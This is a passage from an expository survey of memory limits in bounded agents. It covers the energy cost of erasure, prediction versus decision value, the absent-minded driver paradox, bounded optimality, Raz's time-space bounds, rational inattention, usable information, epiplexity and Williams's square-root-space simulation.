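A second example varied how strongly actions influenced observations. When actions had either no influence or complete control, the agents that predicted best also extracted the most work. At intermediate levels of influence, the best agents found by numerical search kept only some of the predictive information.

These examples are an exception to the idea that an agent should keep whatever predicts the future. The exception is limited because the theorem shows only that such environments exist, and these agents seek only energy. An agent with another goal might benefit from remembering its actions despite the energy loss.

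### The energy that computers and brains use

Real memories use far more energy than these bounds require. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) used a sensor that could count single electrons to measure erasure at room temperature in a silicon cell of the type used in most computer memory. The cell never reached Landauer's limit, and it became less efficient as erasure became more reliable. At about one error in 700, their formulas, which agreed well with the measurements, give roughly six times the minimum heat.

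Working more slowly wouldn't solve the problem. The charge in a written cell is not at its equilibrium level, so it runs down and releases heat as soon as erasure begins. Reaching the limit would require a memory with two stable states, and this kind of cell has only one.

Commercial chips are much further from the limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules for each bit read from or written to main memory, which is more than two billion times the minimum loss in the two-state world. Switching a single logic gate takes at least 10⁻¹⁶ joules, almost 50,000 times that loss. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS processors could become about two hundred times as efficient, but they would still use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum.

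Brains also use far more energy than the minimum. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* puts the energy for sending one bit through a synapse at about 100,000 kT, 200,000 times the loss in the two-state example. The human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, according to *Information Thermodynamics*. Ten watts equals the minimum loss from about 5 × 10²¹ steps of the two-state world per second.

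A conflicting estimate, from *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, puts the brain's Landauer limit at 2.37 watts, close to the 3 watts the paper gives for computing and communication. To reach that limit, the brain would have to erase about 8 × 10²⁰ bits per second, or more than nine billion per neuron. The 2.37-watt figure comes from a model that treats each new stretch of a neuron's electrical signal as erasing the previous one, and the paper calls the figure a rough reference.

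The theorem therefore supports the thesis in principle, but gives a real brain or computer little reason to forget. A much stronger reason to keep memory small is the energy a computer uses to move each bit, which is the same whether or not the bit predicts anything. As with the weight λ in the bottleneck, a useful bit is worth keeping only if it improves the agent's results enough to justify that energy.

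## Remembering for prediction and remembering for decisions

Much of what a bounded agent could predict makes no difference to anything it might do. This is the main objection to the thesis that such an agent should keep whatever predicts the future.

### The most predictive bit and the most valuable bit

Suppose an agent sees two things at each step: the colour of a lamp, red or green, and which of two doors is safe. The colour and the safe door change independently. The lamp keeps its colour with probability 0.95, and the same door stays safe with probability 0.8, as in the running two-state world. At the next step the agent has to choose a door before it can look again, and it earns 1 unit if the door is safe. Its memory has two states, so it can store only one of the two facts.

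| Stored fact | Bits about the next observation | Chance of choosing the safe door |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the lamp | 0.714 | 50% |
| Which door is safe | 0.278 | 80% |

An agent that keeps the most predictive bit stores the lamp's colour and has to guess the door. Rare events can widen this gap between what helps prediction and what helps decisions. If a warning light comes on once in a hundred steps, always just before a flood, it provides only 0.08 bits about the next step on average. That is about a ninth of what the lamp provides, but forgetting that the light came on could be fatal.

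Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2020) found something similar in *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL*, where they trained programs to control simulated bodies from camera images. They also trained the programs to compress the past into a summary that predicts the future. This generally made learning faster, but it made little difference when an arm had to reach for a target. When they decoded the summary for that task, they could recover the target's position but not the arm's pose. To learn the summary, the program had to pick out the true future from several recorded ones. The target stayed in one place during each recording and moved between recordings, so its position was enough to identify the true future.

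Lee and colleagues solved the problem by randomly shifting the images by up to four pixels, after which the summary included the arm. An exact measure of predictive information would have included the arm's pose from the start, so the error came from how they estimated that information. But a program with limited memory could make the same mistake even with an exact measure, as the lamp and door examples show.

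### Measuring a memory by the cost of its errors

One remedy is to score a memory by how badly the agent acts on it, as Fox and Tishby's cost function does. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for agents that are still learning about their environment. It uses rate-distortion theory, where the penalty for an action is its shortfall, or how much less reward the agent can expect from it than from the best action. The rate is the mutual information between the environment and the action. The agent looks for the rule for choosing actions that has the lowest average shortfall at a given rate.

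When memory is scored this way, the agent in the example should store nothing about the lamp, because the lamp's colour does not affect the shortfall. With a full bit about the door, the agent chooses wrongly 20 per cent of the time. The error rate rises to 26.6 per cent with half a bit and to 50 per cent with no information about the door.

Arumugam and colleagues apply the method to an agent that chooses repeatedly among K actions with unknown average rewards between 0 and 1. A standard method, Thompson sampling, draws one possible environment at random from the agent's belief and takes the best action for it. Their version instead aims for an action that the agent can identify with at most R units of information. Over T steps, its expected total shortfall is at most

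√(½ · K · T · R) + T · √D

where R is in natural units of 1.44 bits, and D is the smallest average squared shortfall that R allows at the start. If there are ten actions and the agent has no idea which is best, 2.3 units are enough to identify the best one. D is then zero, and the bound for 10,000 steps is about 339 units of reward. A lower R reduces the first term, since the agent has less to learn. But the second term grows in proportion to time and the first only with its square root, so settling for a simpler target makes sense mainly when time is short or the loss is very small.

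In a simulation with three actions, the agent initially believed that the actions' average rewards were about −1, 0 and 1, with considerable uncertainty. When the penalty on using information was small, the agent explored as in ordinary Thompson sampling. With a moderate penalty it always took the action that looked best, and with a very large one it chose at random. Random choice can't be optimal here, because always taking the action that looks best requires no information about the environment beyond the initial belief and therefore beats random choice whatever the penalty. The algorithm probably stopped too early, since it starts from random choice and moves away from it more slowly as the penalty grows.

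Arumugam and colleagues also assume that the agent maintains its belief perfectly but can use only part of it when it acts, so the theory's limit is not on memory. They cite evidence that brains sometimes work this way. Recordings from the visual cortex of mice show sensitivity to differences in angle as small as 0.37 degrees, but the behaviour of trained mice shows sensitivity only to differences of 20 to 30 degrees. They acknowledge that a real agent must also select what to retain, and suggest treating that as another compression problem, but leave open what its penalty should be.

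Scoring a memory by its shortfall ties it to one goal. An agent that stored only which door is safe would have to guess if it were asked for the colour of the lamp. Arumugam and colleagues describe the same dependence for models of the world. Two models are *value-equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of estimates of how good each state is if, for every policy and estimate in those sets, they give the same total for the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. If the sets include every policy and every estimate, no other model is equivalent to the true one. As the sets shrink, a greater number of simplified models become good enough, but these may fail for a policy outside the set.

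### Storing information before the task is known

An agent that will face many tasks has a reason to remember more than any one of them requires. The argument goes back to Conant and Ashby, who claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. John Wentworth argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that their proof shows only that such a regulator's output is a function of the system's state. Since the proof lets the regulator see that state directly, a device that copies its input would count as a model.

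In Wentworth's version, information arrives in two parts. The agent first receives data X about a system in state S and stores a summary, M. Later it receives a second input, Y, which determines the task, and it must act on M and Y alone. The agent acts optimally, and M contains as little information as that allows. Wentworth then shows that M must be equivalent to the posterior, the agent's belief about S given X:

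1. Before Y arrives, the agent's position amounts to a strategy, which is a list of what it would do for each possible Y.
2. If two data sets give the same posterior, the same strategy is optimal for both. Telling them apart would waste memory, so the smallest M does not.
3. Suppose two data sets give different posteriors, and there is at least one task for which the best action differs between them. An agent with the same M in both cases would act wrongly in one of them, so M must differ.
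4. If such a task exists for every pair of different posteriors, M distinguishes two data sets exactly when their posteriors differ.

If its future tasks are varied enough, an agent whose only goal is to act well has to keep all the information in the data about the system. The proof does not assume that prediction is one of the agent's goals.

That condition is hard to meet. In the noisy two-state world, one sighting of A gives a belief of 0.8 in A, and two in a row give 0.895. An agent that only has to guess the state can treat the two beliefs alike, since A is the best guess either way. Suppose someone may offer it a ticket that costs 0.85 units and pays 1 unit if the world is in A. It should refuse after one sighting and buy after two, so it has to remember the difference. But ten possible prices divide beliefs into at most eleven groups. After ten steps the agent could have any of 1,024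 beliefs, and separating them all would take at least 1,023 prices.

The theorem also requires perfect play on every task, however rare or low-stakes. Suppose the price of the ticket is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that acts on a belief q when the correct belief is p then loses an average of (p − q)²/2 units. If it stores the correct belief rounded to the nearest of ten evenly spaced values, the error is at most 0.05 and the average loss is at most 0.00125 units per ticket. An agent with ten memory states can therefore play almost perfectly at any single step.

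The memory is a "model" only in a weak sense, because the theorem determines which data sets it distinguishes but not how it represents them. In the noisy two-state world, every history leads to a different belief, so a plain record of all observations would satisfy the theorem. The posterior is also only as good as the assumptions the agent used to compute it.

The argument is most useful as a reason to expect that prediction is a better guide to what a bounded agent should store when its tasks are varied. With tickets at every price, the loss is half the squared error of the forecast. In the lamp example, the agent might sometimes have to name the lamp's next colour instead of choosing a door, for the same reward. If this happens more than 40 per cent of the time, storing the lamp's colour earns more than storing the safe door, so the most predictive bit is also the most valuable. An agent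 that expects to choose a door nine times out of ten should still store the safe door.

### Choosing a world that is easy to predict

So far the agent's actions have not affected what it needs to predict. An agent that can influence its observations can predict better either by improving its memory or by seeking out situations that suit the memory it has.

Still (2007), in *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning*, includes both in one objective. The learner chooses a memory M and an action A to maximise

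I(M, A; future) − λ I(history; M) − μ I(history; A)

The weights λ and μ penalise complicated memories and complicated policies. Still shows that the best policy favours actions whose results the memory predicts accurately, which gives the learner a reason to control its surroundings. It also favours actions whose results differ from the average future, which gives the learner a reason to explore. Many learning programs explore by choosing partly at random, but this second preference remains even when the policy is deterministic.

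Because the objective counts information, it gives no credit for a world in which nothing happens. The result is different if the agent tries only to avoid surprise. The table compares four things an agent with ample memory might watch:

| What the agent watches | Average surprise per step (bits) | Information from the past about the next observation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A lamp that never changes | 0 | 0 |
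| Tosses of a fair coin | 1 | 0 |
| The two-state world, seen directly | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| The repeating sequence 0011 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that minimises surprise is indifferent between the unchanging lamp and the sequence 0011. If storage also carries a penalty, the agent prefers the lamp, because tracking the sequence takes four memory states and tracking the lamp takes one.

Maximising predictive information avoids the dull room, but it doesn't lead to anything useful either. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose which of two colours to make a lamp. Knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the next observation, which would otherwise be 1 bit. The agent therefore gets the highest possible score for a single observation with two possible values, even though it has no memory, its policy ignores its history, and it learns nothing else about the world. In Still's account, prediction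 is a first step, and a model of animal behaviour would also need other constraints, such as energy use.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, tested how a program behaves when it is rewarded for a task but penalised for each bit it takes from an observation beyond what it predicted from the previous step. The program could reduce the penalty by learning a better model or by going where its model predicted well. At 0.3 bits per observation, a simulated walking robot trained this way scored 3,562, compared with 1,978 for the best alternative method. It also performed better when observations went missing.

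Two simulated driving tasks rewarded programs for driving fast without collisions. Programs with a tight limit on information overtook fewer cars. They also stayed more than 30 metres behind the car in front, because they needed more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres. Nothing in the objective rewarded this apparent caution beyond the need to avoid collisions. Eysenbach and colleagues note that programs using few bits often earn less reward on the task they trained for, and that the situations most worth exploring may be the hardest to compress.

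Such an agent could end up in a dull world. Suppose it earns 0.8 units per step by keeping an exact record of which door is safe, and could earn 0.7 in a room where nothing changes. Keeping the record up to date takes 0.722 bits of unpredicted information per step. Once the penalty per bit exceeds 0.14 units, the agent does better to move to the unchanging room. If neither place offered a reward, any penalty above zero would make the unchanging room the better choice.

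### The absent-minded driver

Memory loss can also change what counts as a good decision. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and at each one the driver can't remember whether they have already passed another.

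A driver who always turns off gets 0, and one who never does gets 1. Tossing a coin at each exit gives an average of 1.25. If p is the probability of driving on, the average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, so the best plan is to turn off with probability 1/3, which gives an average of 1.33. Randomising helps because the driver applies the same rule twice in one trip and needs it to give different results. Piccione and Rubinstein include Isbell's 1957 proof that some deterministic plan is always at least as good as any random one, unless the agent can meet the same situation twice in one run without knowing it.

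The trouble starts when the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Under the best plan, every trip reaches the first exit and two thirds of trips reach the second, so the chance that this is the first exit is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If the driver now picks a new p for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff is

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

The original plan gives 1.6 by this formula, but turning off with probability 2/3 gives 1.8. The driver therefore seems to have a reason to change plans, although nothing unexpected has happened. But a driver who followed the new plan at every exit would average only 1. The 0.6 probability of being at the first exit assumes that the driver followed the old plan at any earlier exit. Under the new plan, it would be 0.75. The only plan that the driver would have no reason to change at an exit is to turn off with probability 5/9, which averages 1.19.

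*The Absent-Minded Driver* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) argues that there is no paradox. The driver at an exit decides only what to do there and takes the behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose the driver would turn off at the other exit with probability 1/3. Turning off now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, where 2 is the expected payoff after passing the first exit. The two choices are worth the same, so the driver has no reason to depart from the original plan.

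In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept that this assumption removes the conflict but deny that it is the only reasonable one. They ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when the same circumstances will produce the same reasoning at the next exit. They also discuss a puzzle that Grove and Halpern raised, in which the driver values the trip at 1.33 before leaving, but the same plan seems to be worth 1.6 at an exit. The second figure is higher because it counts a trip once for each exit it reaches, and only trips that reach both exits have a positive payoff.

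Counting each trip once would bring the value at the exit back to 1.33, but it can lead the driver to accept losing bets. Suppose half of all trips are short and pass one exit, and half are long and pass two. A driver who counts each trip once thinks there is an even chance of being on a short trip, and accepts a bet that wins 1.10 on a short trip and loses 1 on a long one. Someone who offers this bet at every exit wins twice on each long trip, so the driver loses an average of 0.45 per trip.

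A designer who fixes a bounded agent's control policy in advance has an easier choice, because the plan that turns off with probability 1/3 has the highest average payoff. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the best initial plan the normative rule. The difficulty arises for an agent that replans as it goes and can't remember whether it has already done so. One reliable bit recording whether the driver has passed an exit would remove the conflict and raise the payoff from 1.33 to 4.

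## How a limit on memory differs from a limit on computation

The absent-minded driver forgets whether he has passed a motorway exit, but he can work out the best plan instantly. All the models so far limit what an agent remembers from one step to the next but allow unlimited computation within a step. Real agents also have limited time to think, which can change what they should remember.

### The best program for a given machine

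*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives a formal account of agents with limited computing power. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if its program does at least as well in its environment as any other program its machine could run.

Perfect rationality requires an agent to always take the action with the highest expected value, without any delay for thinking. Much of artificial intelligence had settled for a weaker standard, in which a program only has to find the right action eventually. Russell and Subramanian point out that a chess program of this kind may take 10^50 times too long. Before each decision, an agent could instead choose the best calculation to run, but that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original decision.

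In this model, a machine can carry out only a finite number of a program's instructions in each time step. The program uses its internal state and the latest observation to produce a new internal state and an action, which may be to do nothing yet. The designer looks for the program with the highest expected value among those the machine can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score in tournament chess, though it is hard to find.

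Simpler cases can be solved exactly. Suppose a mail-sorting machine has to read an address before the next letter arrives. It has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 units. If it runs several, it uses the best result it has when time runs out. With a deadline exactly ten seconds away, it should run the slowest procedure and earn 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, the expected earnings are:

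| Program | Expected earnings |
|---|---|
| 2-second procedure | 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure | 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure | 0.21 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.25 |
| 2-second, then 7-second | 0.21 |

The slowest procedure gives the best answers, but it finishes in time only three times in ten.

The theory of bounded memory also looks for the best agent among those that satisfy a limit. Russell and Subramanian point to Neyman's theorem about the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. If the game is repeated a known number of times, unlimited players always defect in equilibrium. Neyman limited the players' memory but not the speed of their reasoning, and showed that they can mostly cooperate in equilibrium if their number of memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. A player with fewer states than rounds,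 for instance, can't count down to the last round to defect there.

### What the memory model leaves free

The inference policy in Fox's model can be any rule, and the agent applies it within one step, however hard it is to compute. The agent can therefore act on every logical consequence of what it has stored, an ability philosophers call *logical omniscience*. For example, an agent in this model that remembers a chess position plays perfectly, because the position and the rules of chess determine which moves are best.

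An agent with unlimited computing power has no reason to store its conclusions, because it can work them out again whenever it needs them. A real player who spends a night working out the best reply to an opening should remember it, because there won't be time to repeat the analysis during a game. Yet the player has gained no information in Shannon's sense, because the rules already determined the answer. So learning includes keeping the results of past thinking, which the idea of learning as keeping the predictive part of the past leaves out.

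The model also doesn't count the storage for the update rule. A 128-bit memory that receives one binary observation per step has 2^129 combinations of memory state and observation, so no agent could store a table with an entry for each. A short program might replace the table, but running it would take time. The model doesn't count the designer's work either, although Fox notes that planning in a partially observable world is provably hard.

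Computation within a step may also need workspace, which is scratch storage that the agent clears afterwards. A limit on memory alone does not limit this workspace. A chess program needs to carry little more than the current position, a few hundred bits, from one move to the next, but it may fill gigabytes with the positions it examines while searching for a move.

The distinction depends on how long a step lasts. In Russell and Subramanian's model, a long calculation continues over many steps, so the agent has to keep the intermediate results in its internal state, where they take up memory it could have used for its observations.

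### A sequence that takes little memory to predict

A *pseudorandom generator* turns a short random seed into a much longer sequence that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which a feasible test is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Equivalently, no polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing.

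Suppose an agent knows the generator but not its 128-bit seed. It can store the first 148 bits of the sequence and, with unlimited computation, compare them with the output of every possible seed. Each wrong seed has about a 2^(−148) chance of matching, and there are 2^128 seeds, so the chance that any wrong seed matches is about one in a million. The agent can then replace its record with the correct seed and predict every later bit. For a sequence of a billion bits, the seed and a counter for the agent's position take about 160 bits of memory.

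A computer that tested a billion billion seeds per second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. If the generator is good, no other method is fast enough either. The past still provides 128 bits of predictive information, but an agent with realistic computing power can use practically none of it. That agent should store nothing, whereas one with unlimited computing power should store the first 148 bits.

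Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. A proof would also show that P and NP are different, which means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a related assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, is false. The hypothesis stated that 3-SAT, a standard hard search problem, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c above zero. The new algorithm's running time is roughly 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n/√(log n), according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

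This grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed but faster than any polynomial, so pseudorandom generators may still exist. It also doesn't help with a seed of this size, because with 128 variables and a constant of 1, the formula gives about 2^136 steps, more than trying every possibility. Earlier that month OpenAI had released solutions to 372 other open problems, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that none of them brought P versus NP closer to an answer. The claim that no feasible computation can predict the sequence is therefore still an assumption, although much of cryptography relies on it.

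### A rule that takes a lot of memory to learn

The opposite case is a problem that needs little computation but a large memory. An agent has to discover a hidden string of n bits. Each example gives a random set of positions in the string and whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. If the hidden string is 101 and the example gives the first two positions, the answer is "odd".

Each example is an equation about the unknown bits, and the agent can solve the equations by elimination, as in school algebra. For n = 1,000, an agent that collects 1,010 examples has enough independent equations more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Solving them takes roughly a billion simple operations, which a laptop can do quickly.

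The agent can solve the equations as they arrive. After k independent equations, it can express k of the unknown bits in terms of the other n − k. Recording these relations takes about k(n − k) bits, which peaks at n²/4 when k = n/2. For n = 1,000, the peak is 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes.

Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that an agent with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples to learn an n-bit string. For a 1,000-bit string, n²/25 is 40,000 bits. An agent with slightly more than n bits can succeed by testing one candidate string at a time and moving to the next when an example contradicts it. Each wrong candidate fails half of all examples, so working through the 2^1,000 possible strings takes about 2^1,000 examples. The theorem holds however much the agent computes between examples, because Raz's model allows any rule for updating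 the agent's memory.

The idea of the proof is as follows:

1. Treat each memory state as a set of facts about the hidden string, where each fact is whether some set of positions contains an odd or even number of 1s. Raz shows that any learner can be approximated this way, though it may need many more states.
2. Choose one state that contains n/5 independent facts. To reach it, the agent has to collect these particular facts and not others.
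3. A random example brings the agent closer to this state with only an exponentially small probability. The agent needs a number of such examples proportional to n, so its chance of ever reaching the state is about 2^(−an²), for some constant a.
4. If the memory is small enough, it has far fewer than 2^(an²) states. Even the combined chance of reaching any state with that many facts is then negligible.

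With a large memory, the agent has a state ready for almost any set of facts that the examples might reveal.

Predictive information doesn't measure this need. After k independent examples, the history provides only k bits about the hidden string, and at most n. But the agent must also remember which positions each of those bits refers to, and this record takes up most of the memory. Once the agent has found the string, it can discard the record and keep only n bits. A designer who compressed the whole history at once would count only those n bits and miss the larger memory the agent needs while it is still learning.

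*Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) describes the same kind of limit for hidden strings with few 1s, and also examines rules that involve products of bits. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023), Garg, Raz and Tal proved that an agent whose memory grows more slowly than n^1.5 still needs a number of examples exponential in √n, even if it goes through the same stream twice.

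Raz also used the theorem to design a code in which two people encrypt messages with a shared secret string of n bits. An eavesdropper with less than n²/25 bits of memory learns almost nothing about the messages, even with unlimited computing power, unless the two people use the code exponentially many times. With a ten-million-bit string, the guarantee holds against any eavesdropper with less than 500 gigabytes of memory. A code based on a pseudorandom generator instead protects against an eavesdropper with ample memory but limited computing power.

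| Problem | Little memory, unlimited computation | Ample memory, feasible computation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a pseudorandom sequence | Perfect after about 148 bits | No better than guessing |
| Learning a hidden 1,000-bit string | Exponentially many examples | About 1,010 examples |

### Information as a stand-in for computation

Fox suggests that limits on information can serve as "a proxy for computational limitations". This works best when the work a task takes grows with the number of bits, as in reading, copying or looking things up. It also works for planning with Fox and Tishby's algorithm, whose running time is polynomial in the numbers of world states, memory states, observations and actions. An agent with fewer memory states therefore takes less time to design.

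In other tasks, the number of bits is only loosely related to the amount of computation. Copying a photograph transfers millions of bits with almost no computation, while a very hard yes-or-no question can take a great deal of computation to produce a one-bit answer.

Two well-known theories of limited decision-making use information in this way without modelling how long a decision takes. The economist Christopher Sims developed *rational inattention* in the early 2000s, partly to explain why people respond slowly to freely available information. His agents can observe anything but have a limited capacity to take in information. The theory limits or penalizes the mutual information between the world and what the agent perceives or does.

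Suppose one of two doors is safe, with equal probability, and choosing it earns 1 unit. If each bit of information the agent takes in reduces its payoff by 0.5 units, it does best to learn just enough to choose the safe door 80 per cent of the time. This takes 0.278 bits and leaves an average payoff of 0.661 units, compared with 0.5 for either guessing or finding out for certain. If the agent already knows that one door is safe 90 per cent of the time, it should choose that door without looking, because any further information would reduce its payoff by more than it added.

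Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun start instead from what an agent would do by default, such as following a habit or choosing at random. Deliberation moves the agent from this default distribution over actions, p₀, to a considered one, p. The price is λ for each bit of Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. If action a has utility u(a), the best considered choice is

p(a) = p₀(a) · 2^(u(a)/λ) / Z

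where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a key worth 1 unit is in one of eight drawers, and the agent opens one at random by default. At a price of 0.25 units per bit, it should deliberate until it has a 70 per cent chance of opening the right drawer. This takes 1.26 bits and leaves a net gain of 0.38 units, compared with 0.125 for the default and 0.25 for finding the right drawer with certainty.

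The two theories are closely related. Sims's agent has no fixed default, but Fox notes that if the default adapts over evolutionary time, the penalty for departing from it becomes a penalty on mutual information.

Fox and colleagues used an information penalty to help a Q-learning agent make better use of limited experience. Early estimates of the actions' values are unreliable, so there is little point in always choosing the action that looks best. The penalty keeps the agent close to a default policy at first, and the agent moves away from it as the estimates improve. In a simulated walk beside a cliff, the agent learned the correct values faster than two standard methods. Early in learning, it also preferred routes far from the edge, because random steps there do little harm.

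But the penalty measures how far a choice has moved from the default, not how hard it was to find. If an agent has to try equally likely options one by one, each additional bit doubles the search. Finding a 128-bit seed this way is infeasible, though it moves the agent only 128 bits from a uniform default. A laptop can find a 1,000-bit string by elimination in moments, and that moves the agent 1,000 bits. No fixed penalty per bit can penalize the first task more than the second.

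### Counting only usable information

A different approach is to keep the language of information but count only what an agent can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set V of predictors that the agent is able to use. The usable information that X provides about Y is the reduction in the lowest average surprise these predictors can achieve when they are allowed to use X:

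I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose Y records whether two fair coin tosses came out different. The tosses determine Y, so together they have 1 bit of mutual information with it. A predictor that can only add up separate evidence from each toss gets no usable information, because neither toss on its own makes either value of Y more likely. If the agent first compares the tosses and stores the result, the same kind of predictor gets the full bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, which violates the data processing inequality. For the same reason, the chess player should remember the night's analysis.

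Unlike mutual information, usable information depends on direction. A predictor given a pseudorandom generator's seed can compute the whole sequence, but a feasible predictor given the sequence can infer almost nothing about the seed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a neural network whose internal state may contain a lot of information about something, but in such a nonlinear form that a linear predictor can use very little of it.

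The result depends on the choice of V, which someone has to match to the agent. Finzi and colleagues instead define the limit by running time. They consider programs that can both generate data and calculate the probability of any given data within a time limit T. They look for the program P that minimises

(length of P in bits) + (average bits needed to encode the data using P)

For the best program, the second term is the *time-bounded entropy* of the data, the part that looks random to an observer with this much time. The program's length is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that such an observer can find.

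For a million binary symbols and an observer with a realistic time limit, the values are roughly:

| Sequence | Shannon entropy (bits) | Time-bounded entropy (bits) | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Very low |
| Pseudorandom, 128-bit seed | 128 | 1,000,000 | Very low |
| Two-state world, seen directly | 722,000 | 722,000 | Very low |
| Repeating 0011, random starting point | 2 | 2 | Very low |

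Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. To a time-limited observer, the output looks almost entirely random and contains almost nothing to learn. The other sequences have low epiplexity because very short programs describe them fully.

Epiplexity can be higher when an observer lacks the time to work out the consequences of simple rules. In Conway's Game of Life, an observer with unlimited time could run the rules and predict everything. An observer with less time predicts better by learning about the moving shapes that emerge, which need a longer description than the rules do. Finzi and colleagues give the similar example of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself. It received only the rules, so by Shannon's measure it learned almost nothing, yet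 training produced a large and very capable network.

This makes epiplexity a plausible measure of how much an agent with limited time could usefully learn. Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks and measuring how much of their early prediction error later disappears. They stress that it doesn't indicate whether the structure is relevant to any particular task, so the gap between prediction and decisions remains. The strongest guarantee they prove is that, if pseudorandom generators exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This lower bound grows much more slowly than the power laws seen in some natural data.

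Epiplexity doesn't cover memory limits either. For examples generated from one hidden n-bit string, a program with the string built in predicts every answer, so the epiplexity is at most about n bits. But an agent that has to learn the string from a stream of examples needs either at least n²/25 bits of memory or exponentially many examples. Finzi and colleagues note that their definition could include a memory limit, but they study time limits.

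### Long computations in little workspace

Long computations can be done in much less workspace than researchers once thought. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any computation that takes t steps on a multitape Turing machine can be done in workspace proportional to √(t log t). Such a machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on several tapes, moving one cell at a time. The best previous bound, from the 1970s, was proportional to t/log t.

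The method recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them:

1. Divide the computation into blocks of b steps. The result of each block depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks.
2. Start with the last block and work out which results it needs, then which results those need, and so on. This produces a tree with about t/b levels.
3. Evaluating the tree in the obvious way means storing about b bits at each level, or t bits in all, which saves nothing. An algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz uses the same b bits at every level. It adds new results to whatever the storage already contains and later removes them.
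4. The algorithm also needs about log b bits per level to keep track of its place. The total is proportional to b + (t/b) log b, which is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

For a computation of a trillion steps, √(t log t) is about six million bits, ignoring constant factors. But the simulation that saves this workspace is extremely slow. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) puts the running time of Williams's simulation at 2 to the power of a multiple of √(t log t), so the exponent for the trillion-step computation would be in the millions. The theorem therefore offers no practical way for an agent to think with less workspace. It does show that a limit on workspace, without a limit on time, rules out much less than it seems to. Williams also deduces that some problems need only n bits of workspace but almost n² steps on this kind of machine.

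Williams's proof doesn't in general cover ordinary computers, which can jump to any address in memory. Henzinger and colleagues report that a 2026 result from OpenAI covers them, with workspace that grows roughly as t^(4/5). In *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation*, Shalunov (2026) proved a bound of √(s log s) for circuits with s gates, which would apply to an agent whose update rule is a fixed circuit. In *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams (2026) announced further extensions beyond multitape machines.

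Williams's theorem is consistent with Raz's because the two assume different access to the input. Elimination finds a hidden string of n bits in about n³ steps. For a million bits, Williams's bound of √(t log t), where t is the number of steps, is about 8 billion bits of memory, ignoring constant factors. Raz's theorem requires at least 40 billion bits to learn the same string without exponentially many examples. Williams doesn't count the space that the input takes up, and his simulation can reread the input any number of times. Raz's agent sees each example once and loses whatever it doesn't store. If it could write the examples in a notebook and consult them freely, it would need much less memory of its own. An agent with enough time can recompute a forgotten conclusion from evidence it still has, but more computation can't recover an observation that left no trace.

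## What measured memories retain

To judge how well a real memory uses its capacity, one has to measure how much information it holds about the past and about the future. One can then compare these amounts with the bottleneck curve, which gives the most predictive information possible for each amount stored about the past.

### The retina

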